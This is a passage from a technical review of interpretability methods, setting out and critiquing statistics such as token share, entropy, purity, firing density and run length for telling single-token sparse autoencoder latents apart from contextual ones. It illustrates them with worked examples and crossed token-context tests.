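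Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used a version with a yes/no label $y$ in place of the whole vocabulary. The label might record whether the token is "on", or whether it contains a digit. If $\beta$ is the fraction of positions where the answer is yes, the reduction in variance is

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{Var}(f \mid y=0) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(f \mid y=1)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

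The yes/no version is the same statistic with two groups instead of some 50,000. It identifies which token or property matters, whereas the full version shows only that the token matters. The researchers ran several hundred such tests on neurons that recur across separately trained copies of GPT-2. The most common type responded to one particular word or part of a word, and most neurons of this type were in the first two layers.

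They then shifted the labels by one position, so that $y$ described the previous token, and found many neurons that depend on that token, for example on whether it contains a comma. These neurons were most common in layers 4 to 6. Such a neuron could have a token share near zero even though it depends on a single token, so a low share is not evidence that a neuron responds to the wider passage.

A high share can be misleading too, because rare tokens inflate it. A token that occurs once in the sample has an average equal to its only value, so the formula counts that value as fully explained. Suppose that a latent's activations have nothing to do with the token. In a sample of $n$ positions with $m$ different tokens, the expected share is still

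$$\frac{m-1}{n-1}$$

With 10,000 positions and 3,000 different tokens, that is 0.30. The share can be much higher for a sparse latent. If a latent for funeral customs fires five times in the sample, on five words that each occur once, its share is exactly 1, even though it responds to the topic.

One remedy is to calculate the averages on half of the text and measure how well they predict activations in the other half. Another is to leave out tokens that occur fewer than, say, ten times, but this also leaves out latents that detect rare words. More text helps in either case, but it helps less when positions are grouped by pairs of tokens to catch short-phrase latents, because most pairs are rare even in large samples.

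### Token-distribution entropy

The token share measures how consistently a latent treats each token. How many tokens the latent responds to is a different matter, for which Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used entropy. They add up the activation that falls on each token $v$ and divide by the total:

$$p(v) = \frac{\sum_{t:\,w_t = v} f_t}{\sum_t f_t}, \qquad H = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v)$$

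$H$ is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and $\ln m$ if it is spread evenly over $m$ tokens, so $e^H$ can be read as an effective number of tokens. Heap and colleagues introduced the measure to compare SAEs for trained models with SAEs for models with random weights.

An entropy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens were counted as separate. Cho and colleagues report nearly the same average entropy for their single-token latents (2.23) as for all others (2.28). They also report that 92% of a single-token latent's activation falls on its top token, compared with 34% for other latents. If one entry in a list of ten or twenty held 92% of the activation, the entropy could not be much above 0.5. Cho and colleagues most likely merged variants such as "follow" and "followed" when they computed the 92%, but treated each entry in a list of ten as separate when they computed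 the entropy. Both averages are just below $\ln 10$, or 2.30, which is the maximum entropy for ten entries.

### Four latents and the word "bank"

Consider a sample of 1,000 positions. The word "bank" occurs 10 times, and ten other river words, such as "ferry" and "estuary", occur 10 times each. Four latents have an activation of either 8 or 0 at every position:

| Latent | Where it fires | Token share | Entropy |
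|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every "bank" | 1 | 0 |
| B | Half of the occurrences of "bank" | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | One occurrence of each river word | 0.09 | 2.30 ($\ln 10$) |
| D | All 100 occurrences of the river words | 1 | 2.30 ($\ln 10$) |

For latent B, the mean activation is 0.04 and the mean square is 0.32, so the total variance is $0.32 - 0.04^2 = 0.3184$. The average activation is 4 on "bank" and 0 on every other token. The variance of these averages is $0.01 \times 4^2 - 0.04^2 = 0.1584$, so its ratio to the total variance is 0.50. For latent C, the average activation on each river word is 0.8. The variance of the token averages is 0.0576 and the total variance is 0.6336, so the ratio is 0.09.

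Latent A is a single-token latent. Latent B is a token-in-context latent, perhaps one for "bank" when the text is about rivers. Latent C behaves like a contextual latent, since it fires on many words but only on some of their occurrences. Latent D is a lookup table for ten words. Entropy and the token share together distinguish all four latents, but neither is enough alone. A and B both put all their activation on "bank", so entropy can't separate them, and A and D both treat every token consistently, so the token share can't separate them.

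The example also suggests that when a latent fires at a fixed strength on a few uncommon tokens, its token share is roughly the fraction of those tokens' occurrences that activate it. That fraction is one half for B and one tenth for C.

Real latents have activations of many sizes, and the two measures weight them differently. Suppose that a fifth latent has an activation of 8 on every "bank" and an activation of 1 at a tenth of all other positions, whatever the token. It fires 109 times, 99 of them on something other than "bank". Its token share is still 0.87, because variance depends on squared values and the weak activations contribute little to it. Entropy weights activations in proportion to their size, so it would be high over the full sample, because "bank" receives only 45% of the total activation.

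However, Heap and colleagues calculate entropy only over the maximally activating examples, which a language model also reads to write an automatic explanation. If those were the ten strongest positions, the fifth latent would have an entropy of 0, and it would look like a detector for "bank" by both measures. The entropy has to cover the whole sample to include the weak activations.

A list of a latent's strongest activations can mislead researchers about much more than its weak activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined a neuron in a small Pythia model that fires on many unrelated short phrases, including "prime factors". In 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on the token "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who saw only those 20 examples would conclude that the neuron detects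 a German word fragment.

They suggest averaging the activation over all occurrences of each vocabulary item, which they call slightly more robust than reading the top examples. This changed their reading of several neurons that had seemed to respond to the names of athletes in particular sports. The averages were high for words about the sport in general, except for the supposed hockey neuron, which looked more like a neuron for Canada. The token share already uses these per-token averages, so they require no extra computation.

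### The top 30 tokens, and counting what covers 95%

A simpler measure of spread is the share of a latent's activation that falls on a fixed number of tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses 30:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{v \in T_{30}} \sum_{t:\,w_t=v} f_t}{\sum_t f_t}$$

Here $T_{30}$ is the set of 30 tokens with the highest average activation. The paper counts a latent as highly token-dependent if $C$ is above 0.5, and reports that 30% to 78% of candidate "reasoning" latents meet this criterion.

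In the "bank" example, all four latents would score 1, because none of them fires on more than ten tokens. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose would also score 1. A high concentration therefore rules out latents that respond to a wide range of words, but it doesn't show that context is irrelevant.

Low scores can also be wrong, because the paper ranks tokens by average rather than total activation. Suppose a latent's activation averages 4 on "wait", which occurs 1,000 times, and is 6 on each of thirty rare words that occur once each. The rare words fill all thirty places, so $C$ is 180 out of 4,180, or 4%. If the ranking used totals, "wait" would come first and $C$ would be above 99%.

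The score also depends heavily on the text. For layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, 30 of the 100 top candidates score above 0.5 on difficult mathematics problems with worked solutions, compared with 73 on general questions with written-out reasoning. The paper selects candidates separately for each dataset, so some of the difference may come from different latents. The percentage depends on both the SAE and the text, so it can't be quoted as a property of the SAE alone. Concentration also varies with depth. In Gemma-3-4B, it is lower in the middle layers than in early or late ones.

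In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) counted how many different tokens are needed to cover at least 95% of a neuron's activations, regardless of their size. They studied Meta's OPT models, whose MLP neurons use ReLU and so are either active or exactly zero. They excluded the marker that opens each text because it accounts for most of the activations of many neurons.

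A small count isn't enough to make a neuron a token detector, since latent B needs only one token and depends on context. Voita and her co-authors therefore added a condition in the other direction. A neuron qualifies if one to five tokens can account for its activations and if there is a set $D$ of these tokens such that

$$P(f > 0 \mid w = v) \ge 0.95 \ \text{ for each } v \in D, \qquad P(w \in D \mid f > 0) \ge 0.95$$

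The neuron must almost always fire on these tokens and almost never on anything else. Latent A passes. Latent B fails the first condition because it fires on only half of the occurrences of "bank". Latents C and D fail because they need ten tokens and the limit is five. That is the right result for C but the wrong one for D, which depends only on the current token. The limit suits what the researchers were looking for, since most of the groups they found are variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, has 5,351 of these detectors.

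This is the clearest published definition of a token detector because it tests both directions and has a plain meaning. It may be too strict for SAEs, though. A pure detector for "told" fails if the TopK rule sets it to zero at 6% of the word's occurrences.

Voita and colleagues also count pairs and triples of tokens, so their method works for short phrases too. The latent that predicts the "19" in "COVID-19" would fail as a hyphen detector because most hyphens don't activate it, but the pair "COVID" and "-" would presumably cover nearly all of its activations. The method can't be extended to much longer sequences, because these hardly ever repeat. The number of sequences needed to cover a latent's activations then approaches the number of times it fires, whatever it responds to.

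### Gap ratio, purity and the choice of threshold

Cho and colleagues wanted to find single-token latents among millions of candidates on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE latents with their top examples. Their measures use only the 20 top activating tokens of each latent. With $v_1$ and $v_2$ as the two highest activation values, the gap ratio is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

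Lexical purity is the fraction of the $k = 20$ places that the most frequent token takes up, ignoring capital letters and leading spaces:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{k}\max_{u}\left|\{\,i \le k : u_i = u\,\}\right|$$

A third criterion accepts only tokens that begin with a space, which excludes most fragments of words. For the SAEs of GPT-2 small, the number of latents that pass depends enormously on the settings:

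| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Whole words only | Latents found | Percentage in the paper | Percentage of all latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

The two percentage columns differ because the paper counts latents in all twelve layers but divides by the 24,576 in one layer, while the last column divides by the 294,912 in all twelve. The paper's figure of 1.48% for its chosen setting is therefore twelve times the actual share of latents that pass. The same problem affects the rise from 0.8% to 1.48% that the paper reports for wider SAEs, so neither figure is a share of all the latents in the model. Even with a consistent denominator, the loosest setting in the table finds almost fifty times as many latents as the strictest.

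The gap test excludes perfect detectors such as latent A if the list has one entry for each position, because the gap is then 0. If the list has one entry for each distinct token, the next value after "bank" is 0, so the gap is 1 and latent A passes.

The paper's examples fit the second reading better. The latent for "follow" in layer 0 has a purity of 1.00 and a gap of 0.40. In that layer, two occurrences of the same token have nearly the same vector, so the second-highest value could hardly be 40% lower unless it belonged to another form of the word, such as "follows". But latents A and B get the same result on either reading. Like entropy, the gap ratio and purity don't account for occurrences where a latent doesn't activate, so they can't distinguish a single-token latent from a token-in-context latent.

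To check the thresholds, Cho and colleagues counted how many of the automatic explanations on Neuronpedia contain the top token. The proportion rises from 52% at the loosest setting in the table to 61%, 64% and then 81% at the strictest, compared with 8% for latents that don't qualify as single-token. The criteria therefore pick out latents whose strongest examples centre on a word. Context may still matter, because the explanations, like the criteria, are based on top examples, and a correct explanation of latent B, such as "the word 'bank' in texts about rivers", would also contain the token.

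The same figures show that the whole-word rule has little to do with how token-like a latent is. The rule removes 3,863 of 4,227 latents, but the match rate only rises from 61% to 64%, so the explanations of the removed latents must also match about 61% of the time. Most of the drop in the number of latents therefore comes from deciding which tokens count as words.

The paper also defends its gap threshold of 0.3 by comparing it with random numbers. When 20 random shares were drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, the gap exceeded 0.77 in only 1% of cases. The paper calls 0.3 conservative because it is well below 0.77, but a conservative threshold would be above the values that chance produces. If every way of splitting a total into 20 shares is equally likely, about a third of the splits have a gap of 0.3 or more, so any real selectivity must come from purity and the whole-word rule.

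The counts are also sensitive to the underlying data. Cho and colleagues downloaded a second set of top examples and found 219 latents using the top 5 tokens, 171 using the top 7 and 164 using the top 10. Longer lists bring in other words, which lowers purity, so a list of 20 should give fewer than 164, but the first download gave 364. Counts from two exports of the same latents thus differ by more than a factor of two, which is a good reason not to treat 364 as precise.

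Comparisons between SAEs can have much larger errors. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an earlier version of the study, compared two public collections of SAEs for different models and reported that single-token latents are about 46 times as common in layer 0 of GemmaScope as in layer 0 of LlamaScope. The later version says that the method finds almost none in LlamaScope because converting those SAEs from TopK to JumpReLU changed their activation values.

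A search based on decoder vectors instead finds 2,872 single-token latents in the SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B (0.27% of the total) and 3,759 in those for Gemma-2-9B (0.55%), so the shares differ by a factor of two. The true ratio may be larger, because this method can find at most about 1% of the latents in each layer. But much of the factor of 46 probably comes from applying the same thresholds to activations on different scales.

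### Words that are not single tokens

All these statistics treat each token as separate, while a person labelling a latent thinks in words. A common word can have four different tokens, depending on whether it is capitalised and whether it has a space in front. If a latent fires equally on all four versions of "on" and they are equally common, its entropy is $\ln 4$, or 1.39, the same as if it fired equally on four unrelated words that were equally common.

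Merging the versions brings the entropy down to 0, but it can lower the token share. Suppose that a latent fires on every capitalised "On" and on nothing else, and that a tenth of the word's occurrences are capitalised. With separate tokens, its share is 1. After merging, it fires on only a tenth of the occurrences of a single word, so its share falls to about 0.1 and a latent that detects a spelling appears to depend strongly on context. Merging can never raise the token share, because coarser groups explain at most as much variance as finer ones. It is therefore safest to calculate the share on the original tokens and the entropy on both the original and the merged tokens.

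Inflected forms raise the same problem. Cho and colleagues' published definition of purity merges only tokens that differ in capitalization or spacing, but their program also merges words with the same stem, which is how "follow" and "following" end up in one latent. Applying the published definition would give lower purity and identify fewer latents. Merging by stem also requires deciding how far to go. Their latent for "sovereign", for example, includes "sovereignty", a different word with a related meaning.

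Words split into several tokens cause the opposite problem. "Harvard" is a single token after a space, but without the space it becomes "Har" and "vard". A latent that fires at the end of the name must therefore fire on both " Harvard" and "vard", and no rule about capitals or stems would merge these two tokens. Fragments can also belong to many words. For example, "an" occurs in the middle of "Gigantism". A latent for the article "an" that did not fire on such fragments would have a token share below 1, although the only context it uses is the preceding piece of the same word. The 2024 study of GPT-2 neurons therefore plots activations separately for whole words, beginnings of words and later pieces. Some of its near-duplicate neurons for the same token differ in which of these they respond to.

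### The same word in two kinds of text

Even with unlimited data and perfect handling of word forms, a high token share doesn't prove that a latent uses only the current token. Tokens and contexts are correlated, and the formula attributes to the token any variation in activation that the token predicts, even if context causes it.

Suppose that half of a sample is French and half is English, and that a latent has an activation of 8 at every position in French text and 0 everywhere else. In each language, 80% of the tokens occur only in that language, and the other 20% are tokens such as commas and numerals that are equally common in both. The average activation is 8 on French-only tokens, 0 on English-only tokens and 4 on shared ones. The variance between tokens is $0.8 \times 4^2 = 12.8$ and the total variance is 16, so the token share is 0.80. Yet the latent's activation matches the language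 of the passage exactly and may not depend on the current token at all.

The shared tokens settle the matter, because the latent has an activation of 8 on a French comma and 0 on an English one. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* makes this kind of comparison. For a token $v$ and a context $c$, such as French text, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta_c(v) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid w = v,\, c] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid w = v,\, \text{not } c]$$

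A token-level latent has a difference of zero for every token, up to sampling error. The difference is large for many tokens if the latent is contextual, and for one token or a few if it is token-in-context.

Gurnee and colleagues first looked for neurons whose average activation over a passage predicts its language, programming language or source. An average can't distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns, so they then recorded the activation at every token and compared contexts token by token. They use the term "context neurons" for those that passed this test, and show one each for French, code in the programming language Go, and US patent office documents. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but the Go neuron fires on it only in Go code.

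They also set each neuron to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Predictions got worse mostly in the neuron's own context, which supports the labels. Removing a single neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, and by 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

The labels are still approximate. The French neuron also fires on French names in text that is not French, and many of the code neurons do not fire in comments, where programmers write ordinary prose. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a neuron might respond to something else too rare to show up in random samples or per-token averages. They recommend looking at the strongest activations in datasets where the supposed context should be absent, such as text with very little French.

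The comparison also requires someone to think of the right context in advance, since a difference of zero between French and English doesn't rule out a large difference between news and fiction. The sample must also contain the token in both contexts. In a corpus of worked mathematics solutions, "wait" may occur only where the writer is correcting a mistake. A latent for the word and a latent for the word in corrections would then have the same activations, and no statistic calculated from those activations could separate them.

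## Firing rates and the pattern of activation along a passage

Token share, entropy and purity do not depend on the order of the text, so shuffling the positions in a sample would not change them as long as each activation stayed with its token. The order is still useful evidence, because a topic usually lasts for many tokens and a single word does not. A researcher can use it knowing only where each latent fires and which passage each position belongs to.

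### Density and the frequency of the top token

The density of latent $i$ is the share of the $N$ token positions in a sample at which it is active:

$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[z_i(t) > 0\right]$$

A high density does not imply a broad meaning. A detector for "the" fires at roughly one position in twenty in ordinary English, while a latent for French text might fire at one in ten thousand if the sample is mostly English. Density also depends on the settings of the SAE. Under the TopK rule, $k$ latents are active at every position, so the densities of all $n$ latents add up to $k$ and their average is $k/n$, which is about 0.08% for the *Qwen-Scope* autoencoder described earlier. The average is 25% for an SAE that Gao and colleagues trained for GPT-2 small, with 512 of its 2,048 latents active, so a density of 1% would be very low there but high in the Qwen autoencoder.

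A latent's density $\rho$ is more useful when compared with the frequency of its top token in the same text. If that token makes up a share $p$ of positions, at most $p/\rho$ of the latent's activations can fall on it, and at most $\rho/p$ of the token's occurrences can activate the latent. Suppose a latent's top examples all show "wait", which makes up 0.1% of the sample. If the latent's density is 2%, at least 95% of its activations are on other tokens, although many of these may be weak. If its density is 0.02%, it is inactive on at least 80% of the occurrences of "wait", so something besides the token must matter, even if it is only competition from other latents under TopK. A density of 0.1% fits a pure "wait" detector, but it also fits a latent that fires on half of the occurrences of "wait" and on the same number of other tokens.

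### Two latents that fire at 1% of positions

In a sample of 100-token passages, a word latent and a topic latent can both have a density of 1%, meaning that each fires on 1% of tokens. The word latent fires on every occurrence of a word that makes up 1% of all tokens and is equally likely to appear at any position. The topic latent fires on a random half of the tokens in the 2% of passages that deal with its topic, which is also 1% of all tokens. Density therefore can't distinguish the two.

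The passage-level rate, which is the share of passages where a latent fires at least once, does separate them. The word latent misses a passage only if all 100 positions lack the word, so its rate is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

The topic latent can fire in only 2% of passages, and it is practically certain to fire somewhere in each of them, so its rate is

$$0.02 \times \left(1 - 0.5^{100}\right) \approx 0.02$$

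The latents also differ in how likely they are to fire twice in a row. Let $q$ be the chance that a latent is active at the next position, given that it is active at the current one:

$$q = P\left(z(t+1) > 0 \mid z(t) > 0\right)$$

For the word latent, $q$ is 0.01, because the word's presence at one position doesn't affect whether it appears at the next. For the topic latent, $q$ is 0.5, because it activates only in passages about the topic.

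The same information can take the form of a run length. A run is an unbroken stretch of active positions. Every run has exactly one last position, and a fraction $1-q$ of active positions are last ones, so (ignoring runs that the end of a passage cuts short) the average run length is

$$\frac{1}{1-q}$$

This gives 1.01 tokens for the word latent and 2 for the topic latent. The second number is small, even though the topic fills the whole passage, because the topic latent is inactive on half the tokens on average. Its chance of being active is still 0.5 ten or fifty positions later, so it helps to calculate this chance at several distances.

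### Words that come in clusters

The 63% figure holds only for a word spread evenly over the text, and many words are not. Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, split newswire stories in half and compared "Kennedy" with "except", which were about equally common. Each appeared in the second half of 1.2% to 1.6% of stories. If the word had appeared in the first half, its chance of appearing in the second rose to 27% to 40% for "Kennedy", but only to about 5% for "except". Church found that this effect depends on the kind of word and hardly at all on its frequency.

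Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009), in *Beyond Word Frequency*, measured the distances between repeats of a word in an online discussion group about evolution and creationism. Names and ordinary nouns clustered most, and words such as "hence" and "the" clustered least. Detectors for names and nouns might therefore look like topic latents. It is better to compare a latent's passage-level rate with its top token's rate in the same sample than with the 63% from the formula, because a pure detector's rate equals its token's rate however much the token clusters.

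Clustering affects run length less, because a name rarely appears twice in a row except in repetitive text. The table adds two token detectors to the example. One detects a name that occurs five times per passage in 20% of passages. The other detects the token "0", which makes up a random half of the tokens in the 2% of passages that are tables of figures.

| Latent | Density | Passage-level rate | Chance that the next position is active | Average run |
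|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread word | 1% | 63% | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Name | 1% | 20% | about 0 | about 1 |
| Topic | 1% | 2% | 0.5 | 2 |
| "0" in tables | 1% | 2% | 0.5 | 2 |

The detector for "0" matches the topic latent in every column, and code indentation and rows of dashes cause the same problem. Token statistics are needed to tell the two latents apart. The detector has a token share of 1 and an entropy of 0, while the topic latent fires on many different tokens, and on only half of their occurrences even in passages about its topic.

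### Run length against a shuffled baseline

A latent that fires often will have some long runs by chance, so measured runs need a baseline. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured runs in SAEs for five language models, using the 1,000 most frequently active latents in each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the average run grows from 1.1 tokens in layer 0 to 1.8 in deeper layers. When they shuffled positions within each passage, keeping each latent's firing rate there the same, the average stayed between 1.1 and 1.3. When they shuffled tokens across the whole corpus, the average matched the formula for independent firing, $1/(1-\rho)$. The longer runs in deeper layers therefore come from the order of the text rather than from higher firing rates.

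The topic latent already fires at random inside its passages, so shuffling within passages would leave its average run at 2, and a researcher who used only this baseline would see no persistence. Shuffling across the corpus would reduce the average to 1.01 and reveal the clustering.

An average run of 1.8 tokens is still short, perhaps partly because contextual latents flicker, as the conjecture of spurious localization predicts. For a typical latent in the study, 5% to 11% of runs are followed by a single inactive token and then another run. Joining runs across these one-token gaps lengthens the average run by 10% to 44%, depending on the layer.

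In the worked example, joining runs in this way raises the average run length from 2 to 5 for the topic latent and only from 1.01 to 1.03 for the word latent, which makes the contrast clearer. But it can also make a latent look persistent when it isn't. In a list such as "apples, pears, plums, figs", a comma detector fires at every second position if each fruit is one token, and joining across the gaps turns the separate commas into one long run.

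### Whether the information outlasts the activation

When a run ends, the property may have ended too, or the latent may have stopped firing while the model still represents the property. In an experiment that bears on this, Cagnetta and Acevedo took long runs of the most persistent latents in a late layer, removed the latent's decoder direction from the activations at the earlier positions of each run, and measured how much this lowered those activations' average dot product with a later activation.

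In Pythia-160M, the dot product fell by 12.2% when the later activation was the last of the run, and by 8.4% when it was the first one after the run. In Gemma 2 2B, it fell by 3.9% and 0.4% respectively. Much of the information along the latent's direction is therefore still present in Pythia just after the latent switches off, while hardly any is in Gemma 2 2B.

The context-correction experiment of Luo and colleagues, mentioned earlier, covers all latents together. With activations from $\tau$ tokens earlier, the corrected reconstruction is

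$$\hat{x}_{\text{ctx}}(t) = \hat{x}(t) + W_{\text{dec}}\left(w_\tau \odot z(t-\tau)\right)$$

The vector $w_\tau$ has one weight per latent, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, so an earlier activation can contribute only along its own latent's decoder vector. The weights were fitted on 200 documents, separately for lags of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens. The fraction of the SAE's squared error that the correction removed was then measured on 100 other documents.

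For a BatchTopK SAE on Pythia-160M, the correction removed 0.89% of the error at lag 1 and 0.22% at lag 32. On Gemma-2-2B, it removed about 0.40% at lag 1 and about 0.02% at lag 16. In the control with shuffled documents, the correction made the reconstruction slightly worse. At lag 1, between 76% and 91% of the weights were positive, depending on the model and the type of SAE, so most latents, though not all, had some carry-over.

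These effects are small. The Pythia SAE explains about 94% of the variance, so 0.89% of the remaining error is about 0.05% of the total variance. The gain at lag 1 is also weak evidence of lasting context. Attention often copies information about the previous token, so a word detector's direction could reappear one position later. The control doesn't rule this out, because it replaces the previous token along with everything else. The gains at lags 16 and 32 are better evidence, but they are the smallest.

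The experiment is also of limited use for classifying individual latents. It tests whether an earlier activation helps predict the part of the model's current activation that the SAE missed, not whether it helps predict that the latent will fire again. A contextual latent that fires steadily and at the right strength leaves no error for its earlier activations to correct, so its weight should be near zero, as should the weight of a token detector whose information disappears after one position. A clearly positive weight at a long lag suggests that a latent fires too rarely or too weakly for the information it represents. It is simpler to directly calculate the chance that a latent is still active several tokens later.

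### What very dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active at more than 10% of positions. To check whether dense latents are a by-product of SAE training, they removed the directions of these latents from Gemma 2 2B's layer 25 activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, dense latents appeared as before. Dense latents therefore arise from something in the model's activations.

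Dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder vectors. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives that, when the sparsity penalty is very small, a variable active less than half the time gets one latent and a variable active more often is split between two. This fits the observation that dense latents fire at no more than about 50% of positions. Because of the split, the density of one latent in a pair can greatly understate how often the underlying variable is present.

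Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, each with its own automatic test:

| Class | What the latents follow | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4, positive or negative |
| Context-binding | Whatever the current stretch of text is about | More than 75% of changes under steering go in the intended direction |
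| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word type predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent promotes most, or suppresses most, start with the same character |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token the model predicts | More than 0.2 of the encoder vector lies in the ten directions that affect the output scores least |
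| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

These classes cover almost the whole range from token-level to contextual features. Meaningful-word latents, which are most common in the early layers, depend mainly on the current token even though they fire at more than a tenth of positions. They can also fire on several tokens in a row, since nouns and adjectives often appear next to each other. Alphabet latents become dense only at the end of the network, where they help choose the next token. Some nullspace latents affect how confident the model's predictions are, and their activations are hard to relate to the text. The six classes together account for less than half of the dense latents.

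Position latents, which track distance from the start of the text, show most clearly that long runs need not involve meaning. Sun and colleagues left them out of their plot of run lengths because their runs were so much longer than those of other latents. A latent that is active for the first 50 tokens of every 100-token passage has runs of 50 tokens, but its passage-level rate is 100%, which would be odd for a latent with a specific topic. Averaging its activation at each position over many unrelated passages would show that it tracks position, because the same curve would appear whatever the passages were about.

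A run of activations can also continue after the topic changes. Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts and found that some latents in an SAE trained for smooth activations kept firing in texts after the one that had activated them.

Context-binding latents also have long runs, but they seem to follow meaning. To test this, Sun and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a passage of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent in an opposite pair fired for five or more tokens in a row. The model then continued the passage three times, once normally and once steered towards each latent. A language model judged which set of phrases each continuation resembled more. When steering changed the verdict, the change was in the intended direction 81.5% and 76.5% of the time for two of the best pairs, compared with the roughly 50% expected if steering had no consistent effect.

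These changes are stronger evidence than the judge's difficulty in matching continuations to phrases from other articles. A continuation of an article about a casino will resemble other phrases from that article more than phrases about healthcare, whatever effect the steering has. The pairs are also the highest-scoring ones, so they don't show how common such latents are. Sun and colleagues accept that the directions might instead represent a general property that is hard to describe.

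### Examples from the whole activation range

Context-binding latents also show why examples should come from different documents. When a language model labeled one of these latents using five examples from a single text, its labels included "References to the Beautiful Creatures book series" and mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet. Examples from different texts led to much vaguer labels, such as lists of related items.

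Examples should also cover different activation strengths. A simple method is to sort a latent's active positions by activation, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles) and read a few examples from each. The latent described earlier fires at 4 on "the" in mathematical prose and at 1 on other mathematical words or on "the" elsewhere. Its top decile could consist entirely of "the" in mathematical prose. The lower deciles would show that either the word or the context is enough to activate it.

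Weak activations are harder to interpret, but they are not just noise. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, using SAEs for a small model, SmolLM2 135M. For each latent, they took four passages from the same activation decile and added a fifth on which the latent did not fire. People picked out the odd one 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the highest deciles, where guessing would give 20%. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance.

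In another version, all five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different decile. When four passages came from the highest decile and one from the lowest, Llama 3.1 70B identified the odd one 51% of the time. When the four came from a low decile, it did no better than chance. We would expect this if the strongest examples have something specific in common and the weaker ones are more varied. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the active token differs between deciles more than the surrounding text does. If so, a latent's top examples will tend to make it look more tied to particular words than it is.

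A sample from every decile still contains only positions where the latent fires, so for a latent that fires on half of the occurrences of "bank", every example would show the word. The sample should therefore also include occurrences of the top token where the latent is inactive, if there are any.

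## Tests that change the token or the context

If a word and a context always occur together in the recorded text, as "wait" and corrections may in worked solutions, activation statistics can't distinguish a feature for the word from a feature for the context. A researcher can test this by putting "wait" into a sentence about a bus stop, or removing it from a correction, and running the model again.

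### The crossed test

The full version of the test varies the token and the context separately, which takes four inputs. For a latent that seems to respond to "bank" in texts about rivers, they could be:

| | River context | Money context |
|---|---|---|
| "bank" | The canoe drifted towards the bank | She paid in the cheque at the bank |
| Another word | The canoe drifted towards the rocks | She paid in the cheque at the counter |

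The researcher reads the latent's activation at the last word of each sentence. The context has to come before that word, so "The bank was muddy after the flood" would not work, because its context follows "bank".

Let $a_{11}$ be the activation with both token and context present, $a_{10}$ with only the token, $a_{01}$ with only the context, and $a_{00}$ with neither. Then

$$\text{token effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_{11} - a_{01}) + (a_{10} - a_{00})\right]$$

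$$\text{context effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_{11} - a_{10}) + (a_{01} - a_{00})\right]$$

$$\text{interaction} = (a_{11} - a_{10}) - (a_{01} - a_{00})$$

The first two are the average changes from adding the token and from adding the context. The interaction is the extra amount that the context contributes when the token is there. Ideal latents of the three main kinds would give these results:

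| Latent | Both | Token only | Context only | Neither | Token effect | Context effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token detector | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Contextual | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Token-in-context | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7 |

All three have an activation of 8 when token and context are both present, so only the other three inputs tell them apart.

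The ReLU can create a large interaction even when a latent simply adds the contributions of word and context. The latent for "the" in mathematical prose described earlier adds 3 for the word and 3 for the context, with an offset of −5. Before the ReLU, its four values are 1, −2, −2 and −5, which give a token effect of 3, a context effect of 3 and no interaction. The ReLU turns them into 1, 0, 0 and 0, which give an interaction of 1 and token and context effects of only 0.5 each. The values before the ReLU are therefore worth recording too. In a TopK SAE, they also show whether an inactive latent had a value near zero or just missed the top k.

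The three effects can also all be zero for a latent that fires on all four inputs. Suppose a latent is a lookup table for ten river words, including "bank" and "ferry", and the researcher replaces "bank" with "ferry". The latent has an activation of 8 on all four inputs, so every effect is zero, as it would be for a latent that never fires, and only the activations themselves distinguish the two cases. The replacement words should therefore include some unrelated to the original. Synonyms are also useful, but for testing whether the latent groups words by meaning.

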